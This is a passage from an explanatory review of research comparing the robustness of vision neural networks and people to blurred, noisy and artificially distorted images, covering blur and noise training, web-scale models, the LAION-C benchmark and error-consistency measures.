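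AugMix lowered the mean corruption error by 12 points and slightly lowered the error on clear photographs too. Adding repainted photographs lowered the mean corruption error further, but raised the error on clear photographs above that of ordinary training. Other remedies raised the error on clear images far more. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, for example, adversarial training raised the average error of four network designs from 5.4% to 17.3%, while AugMix lowered it to 5.1%.

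Most of the benefit came from variety in the training pictures. An ordinary network got 26.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. Applying one random chain of operations to each training picture lowered this to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty as well lowered it to 11.2%. Mummadi's group also concluded that most of the benefit of training on repainted photographs came from variety.

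AugMix's training pictures may resemble the test pictures more than the list of banned operations suggests. Motion blur averages shifted copies of a picture, and zoom blur averages rescaled ones. AugMix also averages shifted and distorted copies, though only a few at a time, and its gains were larger for motion and zoom blur (18 and 14 points) than for defocus and frosted glass (12 and 10). Averaging misaligned copies also weakens fine contrast, and AugMix's largest gain, 21 points, was for low contrast. This explanation is only a guess, and it can't account for the gain on noisy pictures, because averaging would reduce noise.

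The method also narrowed the typical gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

### Whether a blurry infancy teaches the use of shape

AugMix was not meant as an account of human vision, and children don't learn to see from three overlapping copies of an image. But every child does start out with blurred sight. A newborn's acuity is about 20/400, which means that a baby sees about as much detail from 20 feet away as an adult would from 400 feet.

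In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed that babies' blurry early vision is useful. An observer who can't see detail has to combine information over large areas, and might keep doing so once the detail appears. They trained a convolutional network on faces that started out blurred and gradually became sharp, and it learned to recognise faces across a wide range of blur. A network trained in the opposite order did well on blurred faces and badly on sharp ones.

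Some of the motivation comes from people born with dense cataracts. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*, describe patients whose treatment at 2 to 12 months of age fully corrected their acuity, so they skipped the blurry stage. Years later, they could tell facial features apart but were very poor at noticing changes in how the features were arranged. The US National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested from the results that children who have cataract surgery might do better if their acuity improved more gradually. The patients are an imperfect test of the idea, though, because they had also gone months with almost no useful vision, which could have caused the problem by itself.

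In 2021, Jang and Tong tested whether the result for faces also held for objects. They first showed people grey pictures with different amounts of blur for 200 milliseconds each. Twenty people named ten celebrities from their faces, and another twenty sorted objects into 16 categories. With blur of σ = 12 pixels on a 224-pixel picture, people still recognised more than half of the faces. Objects were harder to recognise, but people stayed above chance at σ = 16. An AlexNet trained on clear objects was close to chance at σ = 4.

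They then trained one AlexNet on photographs of 395 celebrities and another on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Both networks started with images blurred at σ = 8, and the blur fell in stages to 4, 2, 1 and 0. The face network ended up about as robust to blur as people are, even at blur stronger than any in its training. The object network was hardly more robust than one trained only on clear images.

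The object network learned to recognise blurred pictures and then lost the ability. After the training stage with σ = 8, it correctly classified 19.2% of pictures with that blur. After the next stage, with σ = 4, it correctly classified only 0.37% of them, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. Its filters moved to higher spatial frequencies with each stage, while the face network's filters stayed at low ones.

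Jang and Tong argue that the face network had little left to learn. It was nearly perfect on its training pictures by the σ = 4 stage, so later stages hardly changed its weights. The object network could still improve a great deal by using each new band of detail, and doing so overwrote what it had learned about coarse patterns. They ruled out several other explanations. A larger network, VGG-19, behaved the same way. So did networks trained on objects with the same mix of frequencies as faces, on 116 breeds of dog, on 52 species of bird, or simply to tell animate things from inanimate ones.

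The face network may have been nearly perfect because it memorised its small training set of about 46,000 pictures, each of which it was shown hundreds of times. Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNets on about 40,000 pictures of objects in 16 categories, with blur that fell from σ = 4 to 0, and these networks became only a little more robust to blur. A small training set is therefore not enough to preserve what a network learns from blur. This is only a partial check on memorisation, because these networks were shown each picture far fewer times than the face network was. Yoshihara and colleagues also reduced the size of the weight changes as training went on, which should have protected early learning, and tried several learning rates and lengths of training, but none of these schedules did clearly better.

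A third group, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), found something similar in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports that their networks learned to recognise blurred objects by starting with coarse patterns, but the benefit lasted only if blurred pictures stayed in the training. It contrasts this with its own findings on how early blur helps a network learn categories. An early period of blur may therefore help with some kinds of learning, but it does not seem to be enough to explain why adults can recognise blurred objects.

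### Blur that stays in the training

People still see blur as adults, so a fairer model of human experience would mix blurred and sharp pictures throughout training. Yoshihara and colleagues blurred half of each training batch with σ = 4 and compared their networks with 170 people, who gave 6,817 answers online. The network trained on the mix was about as robust to blur as people were, including at strengths it had not trained on. A network trained only on blurred pictures did well only near σ = 4.

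The mixed network could have reached this score by learning two separate skills, one for sharp pictures and one for blurred ones. To test this, Yoshihara and colleagues compared the activity that sharp and blurred versions of the same picture produced in each layer. In an ordinary network, the two patterns became less alike from layer to layer, as the network picked out details that only the sharp version had. In the mixed network, the patterns stayed alike, which suggests it was using features common to both versions.

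Those features did not carry over easily to new categories. When the researchers withheld blurred pictures of one category from training, the network recognised only 19% of blurred pictures in that category, compared with 78% in the others. When they withheld them for eight of the 16 categories, it scored 5% on those eight, which is no better than guessing. The network had therefore probably not acquired a general ability to recognise blurred objects. A person would presumably recognise a blurred teapot even if they had never seen one blurred before.

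The blur-trained network also failed several other tests of human-like sight. In one, alternate square tiles of each picture were grey, which leaves the overall layout visible. People cope well with this, but blur training did not help the network at all. People were also much better than the network at recognising pictures that contained only a narrow band of fine detail. The network's shape bias (how often it classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict) rose slightly but stayed far below people's. With 1,000 categories, blur training hardly changed it.

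Jang and Tong reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024, probably in large part because of how strong the blur was. They trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. One version was trained only on clear pictures. For the "weak blur" version, 69.4% of the pictures were clear, 21.3% had σ = 1, and fewer than 1% had σ of 4 or more. These proportions came from recordings of where people looked, and how far away things were, while they walked about, made sandwiches or ordered coffee. The "strong blur" version was trained on σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often, on the grounds that people always see most of a scene through their low-resolution peripheral vision.

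Weak blur raised shape bias only slightly. Strong blur raised it to over 60%, still well short of people's. With σ = 4, patterns that repeat ten times across the picture keep about half their contrast, enough to show coarse textures such as broad stripes or a mass of bottles. With σ = 8, they keep about 8%, leaving a network little to use except overall shape. This difference in blur strength could explain why Yoshihara's networks gained so little. Even the one trained only on pictures blurred with σ = 4 had a shape bias far below people's. But the two studies also differed in other ways. For example, Jang and Tong trained on grey pictures, which removed colour, a cue that survives blur.

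On ImageNet-C, blur training significantly improved accuracy for 14 of the 19 corruptions. Strong blur helped with every kind of blur and noise, and with pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic distortion. It did not help with low contrast, altered colour saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. The failures with fog and low contrast fit what Yin's group had found for networks that depend on coarse patterns. Blur training also made three vision transformers more robust and more inclined to classify images by shape.

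### Comparing the networks with brains

Jang and Tong also compared the network's internal activity with brain activity, because better scores alone don't show that a network processes images as people do. They used published brain scans of ten people who had looked at clear, blurred and high-pass filtered objects. For each area of the visual cortex and each layer of a network, they calculated how similar the responses to different objects were. They then measured how well the similarities in the brain agreed with those in the network.

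With all the pictures combined, the blur-trained networks agreed better with the brain than ordinary networks, both in early visual areas and in later ones that respond to objects. Surprisingly, they had no advantage on the blurred pictures. The gain in early areas came from the clear and high-pass filtered pictures. Ordinary networks told high-pass filtered objects apart too well compared with people's early visual areas, where the responses to different objects were easy to confuse. Blur training made the networks confuse these objects too.

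Recordings from single neurons in macaque monkeys gave a more mixed result. Strong-blur networks predicted the neurons' responses better in V1 and V2, the earliest areas of the visual cortex, but not in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, which lies further along the pathway and is more involved in recognising objects. Jang and Tong made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. There is fairly good evidence that blur training makes a network's early stages more like the brain's, but weaker evidence for the stages that matter most for naming what is in a picture.

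The results also pose a difficulty for the claim that blur in everyday life makes human vision robust. Training with weak blur, designed to match how often objects are out of focus in daily life, had small effects, although the paper describes its estimate of everyday blur as conservative. The large effects came from strong blur, which is realistic only if seeing something in the corner of one's eye teaches the visual system much as a blurred photograph teaches a network. An exploratory test gives this some support. An AlexNet trained partly on pictures that were sharp in the centre and increasingly blurred towards the edge also became more robust and relied more on shape.

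### Noise, weather and the strength of the degradation

Training on noise is another way to approach the same question, because strong random grain is rare in everyday life. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, tested how well 20 people and eight standard networks recognised objects in two kinds of noise. Pixel noise changes every pixel independently. Correlated noise has the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as a natural photograph, so it looks like cloudy blotches. They varied the photograph's share of the mixture from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise), and found the share at which each person and network got half the pictures right.

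People needed a share of 0.255 in pixel noise and 0.315 in correlated noise, while the networks needed 0.535 and 0.446. The networks did worse than people with both types, and pixel noise was harder than correlated noise for the networks but easier for people. Averaging over a small area easily reduces pixel noise, but standard networks apparently fail to do this.

Jang and colleagues then trained a VGG-19 on a mixture of clear pictures and both kinds of noise. It could recognise images with a smaller share of photograph than any of the 20 people needed, and pixel noise was now easier for it than the other kind, as it was for people. The training had to include clear pictures, because networks trained at a single level of noise got better at that level but lost accuracy on clear pictures. Training worked well when the photograph's share was 0.2, but at 0.1 the noise was so strong that the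 network had trouble learning at all.

A network can outperform people without resembling them, so the researchers also compared the two on individual pictures. Another 20 people watched each of 800 objects emerge slowly from pixel noise and stopped the display when they could name it. The noise levels at which the ordinary VGG-19 recognised each picture correlated with people's at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between pictures. For the noise-trained network the correlation was 0.53, or about 28%. The averages of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.94. Noise training therefore makes a network more like people in which pictures it finds hard, but the network still doesn't capture most of what makes a picture hard for people.

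The noise-trained network also did well on salt-and-pepper noise, which seems to contradict the Tübingen result that training on uniform noise did not help with it. One possible reason is that Jang's networks had already learned from clear pictures and continued to see them. Another is that strong Gaussian noise turns many pixels black or white, which uniform noise does less often, so salt-and-pepper noise may have resembled the noise used in training. In a small test with 102 web photographs of vehicles in bad weather, a noise-trained network again beat an ordinary one, mainly on pictures that people rated as moderately or strongly degraded.

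In the conference poster *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on clear pictures, blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain. They compared the networks with people who watched 800 pictures gradually become clearer. Blur training improved robustness most broadly, to noise as well as blur. Noise training helped greatly with noise but only modestly with blur. Weather training helped least, although weather is the most natural of these degradations.

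Parde and colleagues think the weather pictures were too mild. When they weakened the noise in the training pictures, the noise-trained networks became much less robust, about as weak as the weather-trained ones. This agrees with the difference between weak and strong blur in 2024. It also suggests that training on a realistic sample of bad photographs won't be enough, since most of them are only slightly bad.

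All the training on degraded images made the networks more like people in which pictures they found hard. The networks trained on noise matched people best, but those trained on blur were robust to the widest range of images. Which training counts as more human-like therefore depends on whether one measures the match with people's difficulties or the range of robustness.

### Contrast, and the order of development again

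All these experiments reduce infant vision to blur, but babies also see little colour and miss faint differences in brightness. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gathered measurements of acuity, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25, and changed a network's training pictures to match. In their balanced version, each pass through the training pictures stands for two months of life.

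They modelled contrast sensitivity by splitting each picture into striped patterns and deleting the weak ones. At an age of t months, a pattern disappears if its power is below

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ sets how quickly the threshold falls with age. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and nothing disappears.

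Lu and colleagues then trained networks with each part of development separately and in combination. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. Acuity development alone raised it to 0.41, and acuity with colour to 0.44. Contrast development alone raised it to 0.73, and all three together to 0.85, close to the human range. They conclude that contrast sensitivity is the main cause of the increase and that earlier research overemphasised blur. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but a difference as large as that between 0.41 and 0.73 is unlikely to be due to chance variation between training runs.

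It is less clear that the contrast step works better than blur. Fine patterns in photographs are usually weak, so deleting weak patterns removes mostly fine detail, as blur does. Unlike blur, the contrast step keeps strong fine patterns and deletes faint coarse ones, and Lu and colleagues argue that this is why it favours shape. But the contrast step also lasts longer, because contrast sensitivity matures much more slowly than acuity. If acuity is nearly adult after a year, as Jang and Tong describe, the blurriest period takes up about six of the 150 training passes, and the network spends the rest of its training on almost clear pictures. The strong-blur networks of 2024 exceeded 60% without any contrast step, with blur in four fifths of their pictures throughout training. A fair comparison would need blur that removes as much detail as the contrast step, for as long.

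Acuity development alone helped Lu's networks with motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression but hardly at all with noise, whereas strong blur in the 2024 study helped with noise too. The same difference in duration may explain this.

Lu and colleagues also found that the order of the developmental stages matters. When the network saw the same settings in random order, its shape bias was lower than with the natural order. Jang and Tong's object networks had counted against the idea that order matters in 2021, but the two studies measured different things. The 2021 networks lost the ability to recognise blurred objects, while the shuffling test measured whether a network goes by shape when a sharp picture offers conflicting cues. Lu and colleagues' slow contrast schedule may also have left no long final stage of clear pictures in which the network could overwrite its early learning.

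As with AugMix, these networks' clean accuracy depended on the settings. On a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the developmental training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy. Its accuracy on blurred faces and objects came close to that of the people in Jang and Tong's 2021 study. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.

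Shape bias can overstate how well a network uses shape. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on scenes whose parts are arranged to form a hidden outline. A network trained on repainted photographs, which has a high shape bias, identified only 14% of the outlines, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The developmental version with the highest shape bias did better, but still identified only 36%, in a task that Lu and colleagues describe as effortless for people.

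## Web-scale training and the claim that machines have caught up

The networks in these training experiments learned from at most a few million pictures, which the researchers had often degraded on purpose. Meanwhile, technology companies were training vision models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, mostly to make them more accurate in general. By 2021, some of these web-scale models outscored people in the same kind of laboratory test that networks had failed three years earlier.

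### Seventeen tests and 52 models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used the degradations from the Tübingen study of 2018, such as blur, noise and low contrast. The other five contained sketches, traced edges, silhouettes, photographs repainted as paintings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but this time everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures, so the researchers could also compare people and models picture by picture. People gave 85,120 answers in total.

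Each model's score is its average accuracy over the 17 sets, excluding undegraded pictures and any strength of degradation at which people got fewer than 20% right. The table gives the scores of some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Training pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, BiT version | 14 million | 65.4 |
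| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 67.7 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 70.6 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 |

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions, came close to people's average accuracy. The ViT-L trained on 14 million pictures exceeded that average, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained partly on labels that another network predicted, exceeded it by a wide margin.

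Although the averages don't show it, people remained more robust than models on sketches, silhouettes, edges, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and blur. Models did better on 12 of the sets. Geirhos and colleagues limit their claim to what people can recognise in a single glance, and note that people might have scored higher with more time.

The researchers released the 17 sets, the human answers and their testing code as a public toolbox called *modelvshuman*. Anyone can test a new model on the same pictures and compare it with the same people, which is why these data keep appearing in later work.

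### How much was due to the data

Geirhos and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores of all 52 vision models to separate the effects of training data and design. Training on more pictures than ImageNet contains strongly predicted accuracy. Whether a model was a transformer or a convolutional network had no significant effect by itself, although its effect depended on the amount of training data.

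Judging by the published scores, a model's design seems to have mattered when training data was limited and to have mattered little once there was more of it. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the three transformers average 64.8% and the 24 standard convolutional networks average 53.3%, though some of those 24 are old or very small, which lowers their average. Among models trained on larger collections, three transformers average 70.3% and nine convolutional networks average 69.7%.

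Accuracy does not simply rise with the number of training pictures. ResNet-50 gained 9.5 points from training on 14 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million, but training on 940 million added only another 2.3. Noisy Student beat that last version by 15 points with a third as many pictures. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did surprisingly badly, so CLIP's training does not guarantee robustness either. To check whether CLIP benefits from better labels, the researchers used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The new network was no more robust than an ordinary one.

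SimCLR, a network that learns from ImageNet pictures without labels, was much better than the other networks trained without labels on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. Its training process crops the pictures, changes their colours and applies Gaussian blur. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way were just as robust, so the benefit had come from the altered pictures. If a web collection happens to contain enough altered pictures, it could provide the same benefit.

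### Whether the models had seen it all before

The main objection to the claim that web-scale models have caught up is that they may have been trained on similarly degraded images. Li and colleagues distrusted high scores on ImageNet-C for this reason, since blur, noise and compression are common on the web. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier raised a similar concern, suggesting that CLIP's training data probably included many grey or low-contrast pictures, but few like the stranger ones in their tests, such as eidolons.

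The best evidence on the question concerns drawings and paintings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in a well-known test of sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every LAION picture that resembled a test picture more closely than anything in ImageNet did, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest. Its accuracy fell only slightly, which suggested that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

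But removing pictures that closely match the test pictures still leaves other drawings in the collection. A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of the reduced collection, or about 12 million pictures, were still drawings, paintings or similar. The researchers trained a program to tell these apart from photographs, used it to assemble 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on those. This version was markedly worse at recognising drawings and paintings. CLIP had apparently learned to recognise a sketched dog partly by seeing millions of other sketches, even if none closely resembled the sketches in the test.

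Neither experiment tested blur or noise. The equivalent for blur would be to train a model on web pictures after removing all the blurred ones, and then test it on blurred objects. The 2024 result makes it likely that such a model would do worse than CLIP, but it can't show by how much.

How much the objection matters also depends on what one wants to know. Someone choosing a model for a camera that often misses focus has no reason to care whether the model learned about blur from similar pictures. People also have years of experience with blur, so a model familiar with it arguably makes for a fairer comparison. The objection matters to anyone who uses good scores on familiar degradations to predict that a model will cope with unfamiliar ones.

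### Six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions so artificial that they are unlikely to appear in a web-scale model's training data. Each distortion comes in five levels of severity.

| Distortion | What the program does | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each square tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
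| Glitched | Slides random regions sideways and moves the colour channels out of line | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short strokes, each in the average colour of its area | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small pieces of other photographs at random positions | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
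| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |

A mosaic resembles one of Harmon's block portraits, except that each block contains a piece of an unrelated photograph. At their weakest settings, stickers hide about 66% of the object on average and shapes about 62%. At the strongest settings, both hide more than 90%.

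Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that these distortions are unfamiliar. They easily found LAION pictures that looked like ImageNet-C's by searching for the names of the corruptions. They also used a CLIP model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and measured how much the average and spread of these features differed between collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Finally, models did worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This last result is weak evidence, because stickers covering an object can make it hard to recognise even if the distortion is familiar. The feature distance is more direct evidence, but it shows only that LAION-C is further from typical web pictures, and the web certainly contains some photo mosaics and glitch art.

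The pictures come from ImageNet's test photographs. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of ImageNet's labels into 16 broad categories, chose 273 photographs for each, and removed any that showed objects from more than one category. Applying every distortion at every strength gives 131,040 pictures. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

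They tested 58 models and 19 students. The students had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, more than 12 times as long as in the Tübingen tests, and then two seconds to click one of 16 icons. They practised on clear pictures and on distortions not used in the experiment, so that they would not get used to the test distortions beforehand. Each student judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials.

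### People against the best models

The table gives the percentage accuracy for each distortion, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models for which Li and colleagues list full results, and it is not always the same model. The last two columns show one very large vision transformer, ViT-H, before and after training on these distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Best model | ViT-H | ViT-H after extra training |
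|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

On mosaics, glitched pictures and vertical lines, the best model and the best person scored within five points of each other, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model led by 18 points on stickers, 35 on the checkerboard and 41 on geometric shapes. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar distortions, but they also found that models and people still tend to fail on different pictures.

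This is much better evidence of general robustness than a high score on ImageNet-C, because the distortions probably had no close equivalent in the models' training data. The longer viewing time also makes it harder to argue that people lost only because they had too little time.

To test whether the pictures with very low scores still contained anything to recognise, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. At the strongest setting of vertical lines, where every model had done worse than people, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, but on the strongest mosaics it reached only 47.7%. On clear pictures it fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted pictures therefore contained a great deal of information that neither people nor the original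 models were using, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that people might never be able to use some of it.

### Typical models, backgrounds and blur

The claim is about the best models, and most models were not close to them. The average person scored 47.0% over all six distortions, and half of the 18 listed models scored lower. Only two models beat the average person on glitched pictures, and only four on mosaics. Only four scored above 55.2% overall, which is the average of the best human scores for each distortion. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two 2024 chat models since replaced by newer versions, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

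Web-scale training did not guarantee good results either. A mid-sized transformer trained on two billion LAION pictures averaged 36.4%, well below the average person. Another of similar size, trained on the 14 million pictures of the larger ImageNet collection, averaged 47.1%. This second model divided each picture into smaller patches, which may partly explain its higher score.

The best human scores are also less certain than the models' scores. Each student appears to have seen two of the six distortions, with about 300 pictures for each, so the best human score on each distortion is the highest among about six people. A score of 50% on 300 pictures is uncertain by almost six percentage points either way. The best person and the best model differed by less than that on mosaics, glitched pictures and vertical lines, so it is unclear who was ahead. The differences on the other three distortions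 are far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

But the models may lead on stickers and shapes because they use the background, not because they recognise objects better. When stickers cover nine tenths of a fish, a model can still guess "fish" from a bit of water in a corner, and Li and colleagues think that some models used the background this way. People use context too, but most of the models had an extra advantage. They had trained on ImageNet photographs, and the test photographs come from the same collection, so they could learn which backgrounds go with which categories in ImageNet in particular. A fair test would show the same objects in front of unusual backgrounds.

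Li and colleagues suggest another explanation for the lead on covered pictures. The two best models, both called EVA, had trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which is good practice for recognising objects partly covered by stickers. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2 also learned to fill in hidden parts, yet it scored 43.8% on stickers, far better than people do, and only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

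None of the six distortions is blur, so the results do not show that models match people on blurred pictures. They may even suggest that models do not. The best models were far ahead on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, which leave some small areas of the picture with all or most of their fine detail. They had no clear lead over the best people on mosaics and vertical lines, which are more like blur because they replace the fine detail everywhere while preserving the coarse arrangement of colours. But a pattern across six distortions is weak evidence, especially as mosaics and vertical lines also add false edges, which blur does not.

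Direct comparisons on blur are less favourable to the models than LAION-C is. Blur was one of the five sets on which people remained more robust in 2021. That comparison left out the two strongest blurs, with σ of 15 and 40 pixels, because people recognised too few of the pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same human answers alongside a range of models, including versions of CLIP. They found that people often still did better under strong blur, even though the students who gave those answers had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second.

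## When accuracy matches but the errors differ

A vision model and a person who each recognise 80% of a set of blurred photographs may fail on the same 20% or on mostly different ones. If they fail on the same ones, they probably find the same things hard. If they don't, the model misses some photographs that the person finds easy and recognises others that the person can't, so the two are probably using different information.

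Counting the pictures that a model and a person both get right or both get wrong doesn't help much in comparing their errors. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two observers who each get 95% right must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never fail on the same one.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a statistic from the social sciences called Cohen's kappa. Suppose that one observer has accuracy p and the other q, and that one's success on a picture has nothing to do with the other's. They will both be right on a share pq of the pictures and both wrong on (1 − p)(1 − q), so their expected agreement is

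E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If O is the agreement that the researchers actually observe, then

error consistency = (O − E) / (1 − E).

A score of 0 means the observers agree no more often than expected from their accuracies, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures. A negative score means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

In an invented example, a person gets 80% of pictures right and a model 70%. Their expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If they actually agree on 74% of the pictures, their error consistency is 0.12 / 0.38, or 0.32. The table shows how 100 pictures would divide up in this case, if the errors were unrelated, and if the errors were as similar as these accuracies allow.

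| Error consistency | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.32 | 62 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.74 (most similar errors possible) | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the model fails on every picture the person fails on, but the score is only 0.74 because the model makes ten further errors. The highest possible score falls as the two accuracies move apart, so a model with 50% accuracy could score at most 0.40 with this person. If either observer gets everything right, the score is 0 whatever the other does.

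In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency using a hypothetical model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and succeeds or fails at random on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, their error consistency equals the share copied, so a score of 0.3 is what a model would get by copying three results in ten. If their accuracies differ, this holds only when the person gets exactly half the pictures right. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend test pictures on which people score about 50%, so that a model doesn't look less human just because it is more accurate.

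### Networks that fail like one another

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency for sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and for the ten people from the 2018 texture study. On that study's 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people averaged 0.331. Error consistency with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.080 for the much older AlexNet, and 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its developers had presented as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects.

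The networks agreed with one another far more than people did. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 scored 0.711, and the highest score, 0.793, was for two networks of quite different design, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks all used similar strategies, and that people used very different ones.

The evidence that networks make similar errors to each other is stronger than the evidence that their errors differ from people's. People named the shape in about 78% of these pictures and ResNet-50 in only 18%. If the consistency scores count answers as the published accuracies do, accuracies that far apart mean ResNet-50 could not have scored much above 0.12 with an average person, so its 0.068 is over half of what was possible. On line drawings people got 87% right and the networks averaged 23%, which limits the score to about 0.08, so the near-zero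 result that Geirhos and colleagues report was almost inevitable. Similar accuracies allow two networks to score highly but don't guarantee it, so the high agreement between networks is a real finding.

Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison with people because the accuracies were closer, at 75% for people and 54% for the networks. On silhouettes, the networks that did better on ImageNet also made errors more like people's, but this was not true for line drawings or for pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

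None of these pictures was blurred, but the *modelvshuman* tests of 2021 did include blur. In those tests, Geirhos and colleagues found that people still agreed with one another more than with models, although on some sets of pictures the gap was smaller for models trained on more data.

### How far to trust the scores

Klein and colleagues checked the 2021 results by resampling the trials thousands of times and recalculating every score. They found that error consistency is a noisy measure. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of observers can span 0.2, about as large as the difference between people and models. Averaging over many sets of pictures narrows the interval, and the main finding still held. The ranking of the models is much less certain. A version of CLIP came first, but no model's interval was clearly separate from those of the models ranked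 next to it. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 trials per observer.

The LAION-C study also measured error consistency between models and people on its six distortions. Li and colleagues report scores of 0 to 0.4, although their chart caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They note that older models had scored in the same range on other pictures, and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They think models now outperform people by using different strategies.

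The scores are weak evidence for this, though it may well be right. Only one person saw each picture, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. If two people would have scored only 0.4 with each other, then the most consistent models agree with people as well as people agree with each other.

The scores could also be too high. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers. If that list mixed weak and strong distortions, models and people would all tend to succeed on the weak ones and fail on the strong ones. For example, if two observers each get 95% of mildly distorted pictures and 25% of heavily distorted ones right, and their errors are unrelated within each group, their error consistency is 0 in each group but 0.51 when equal numbers of both are combined. A comparison of errors therefore needs pictures of similar difficulty and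 a measure of how well people agree with one another.

### Measuring degradation by human difficulty

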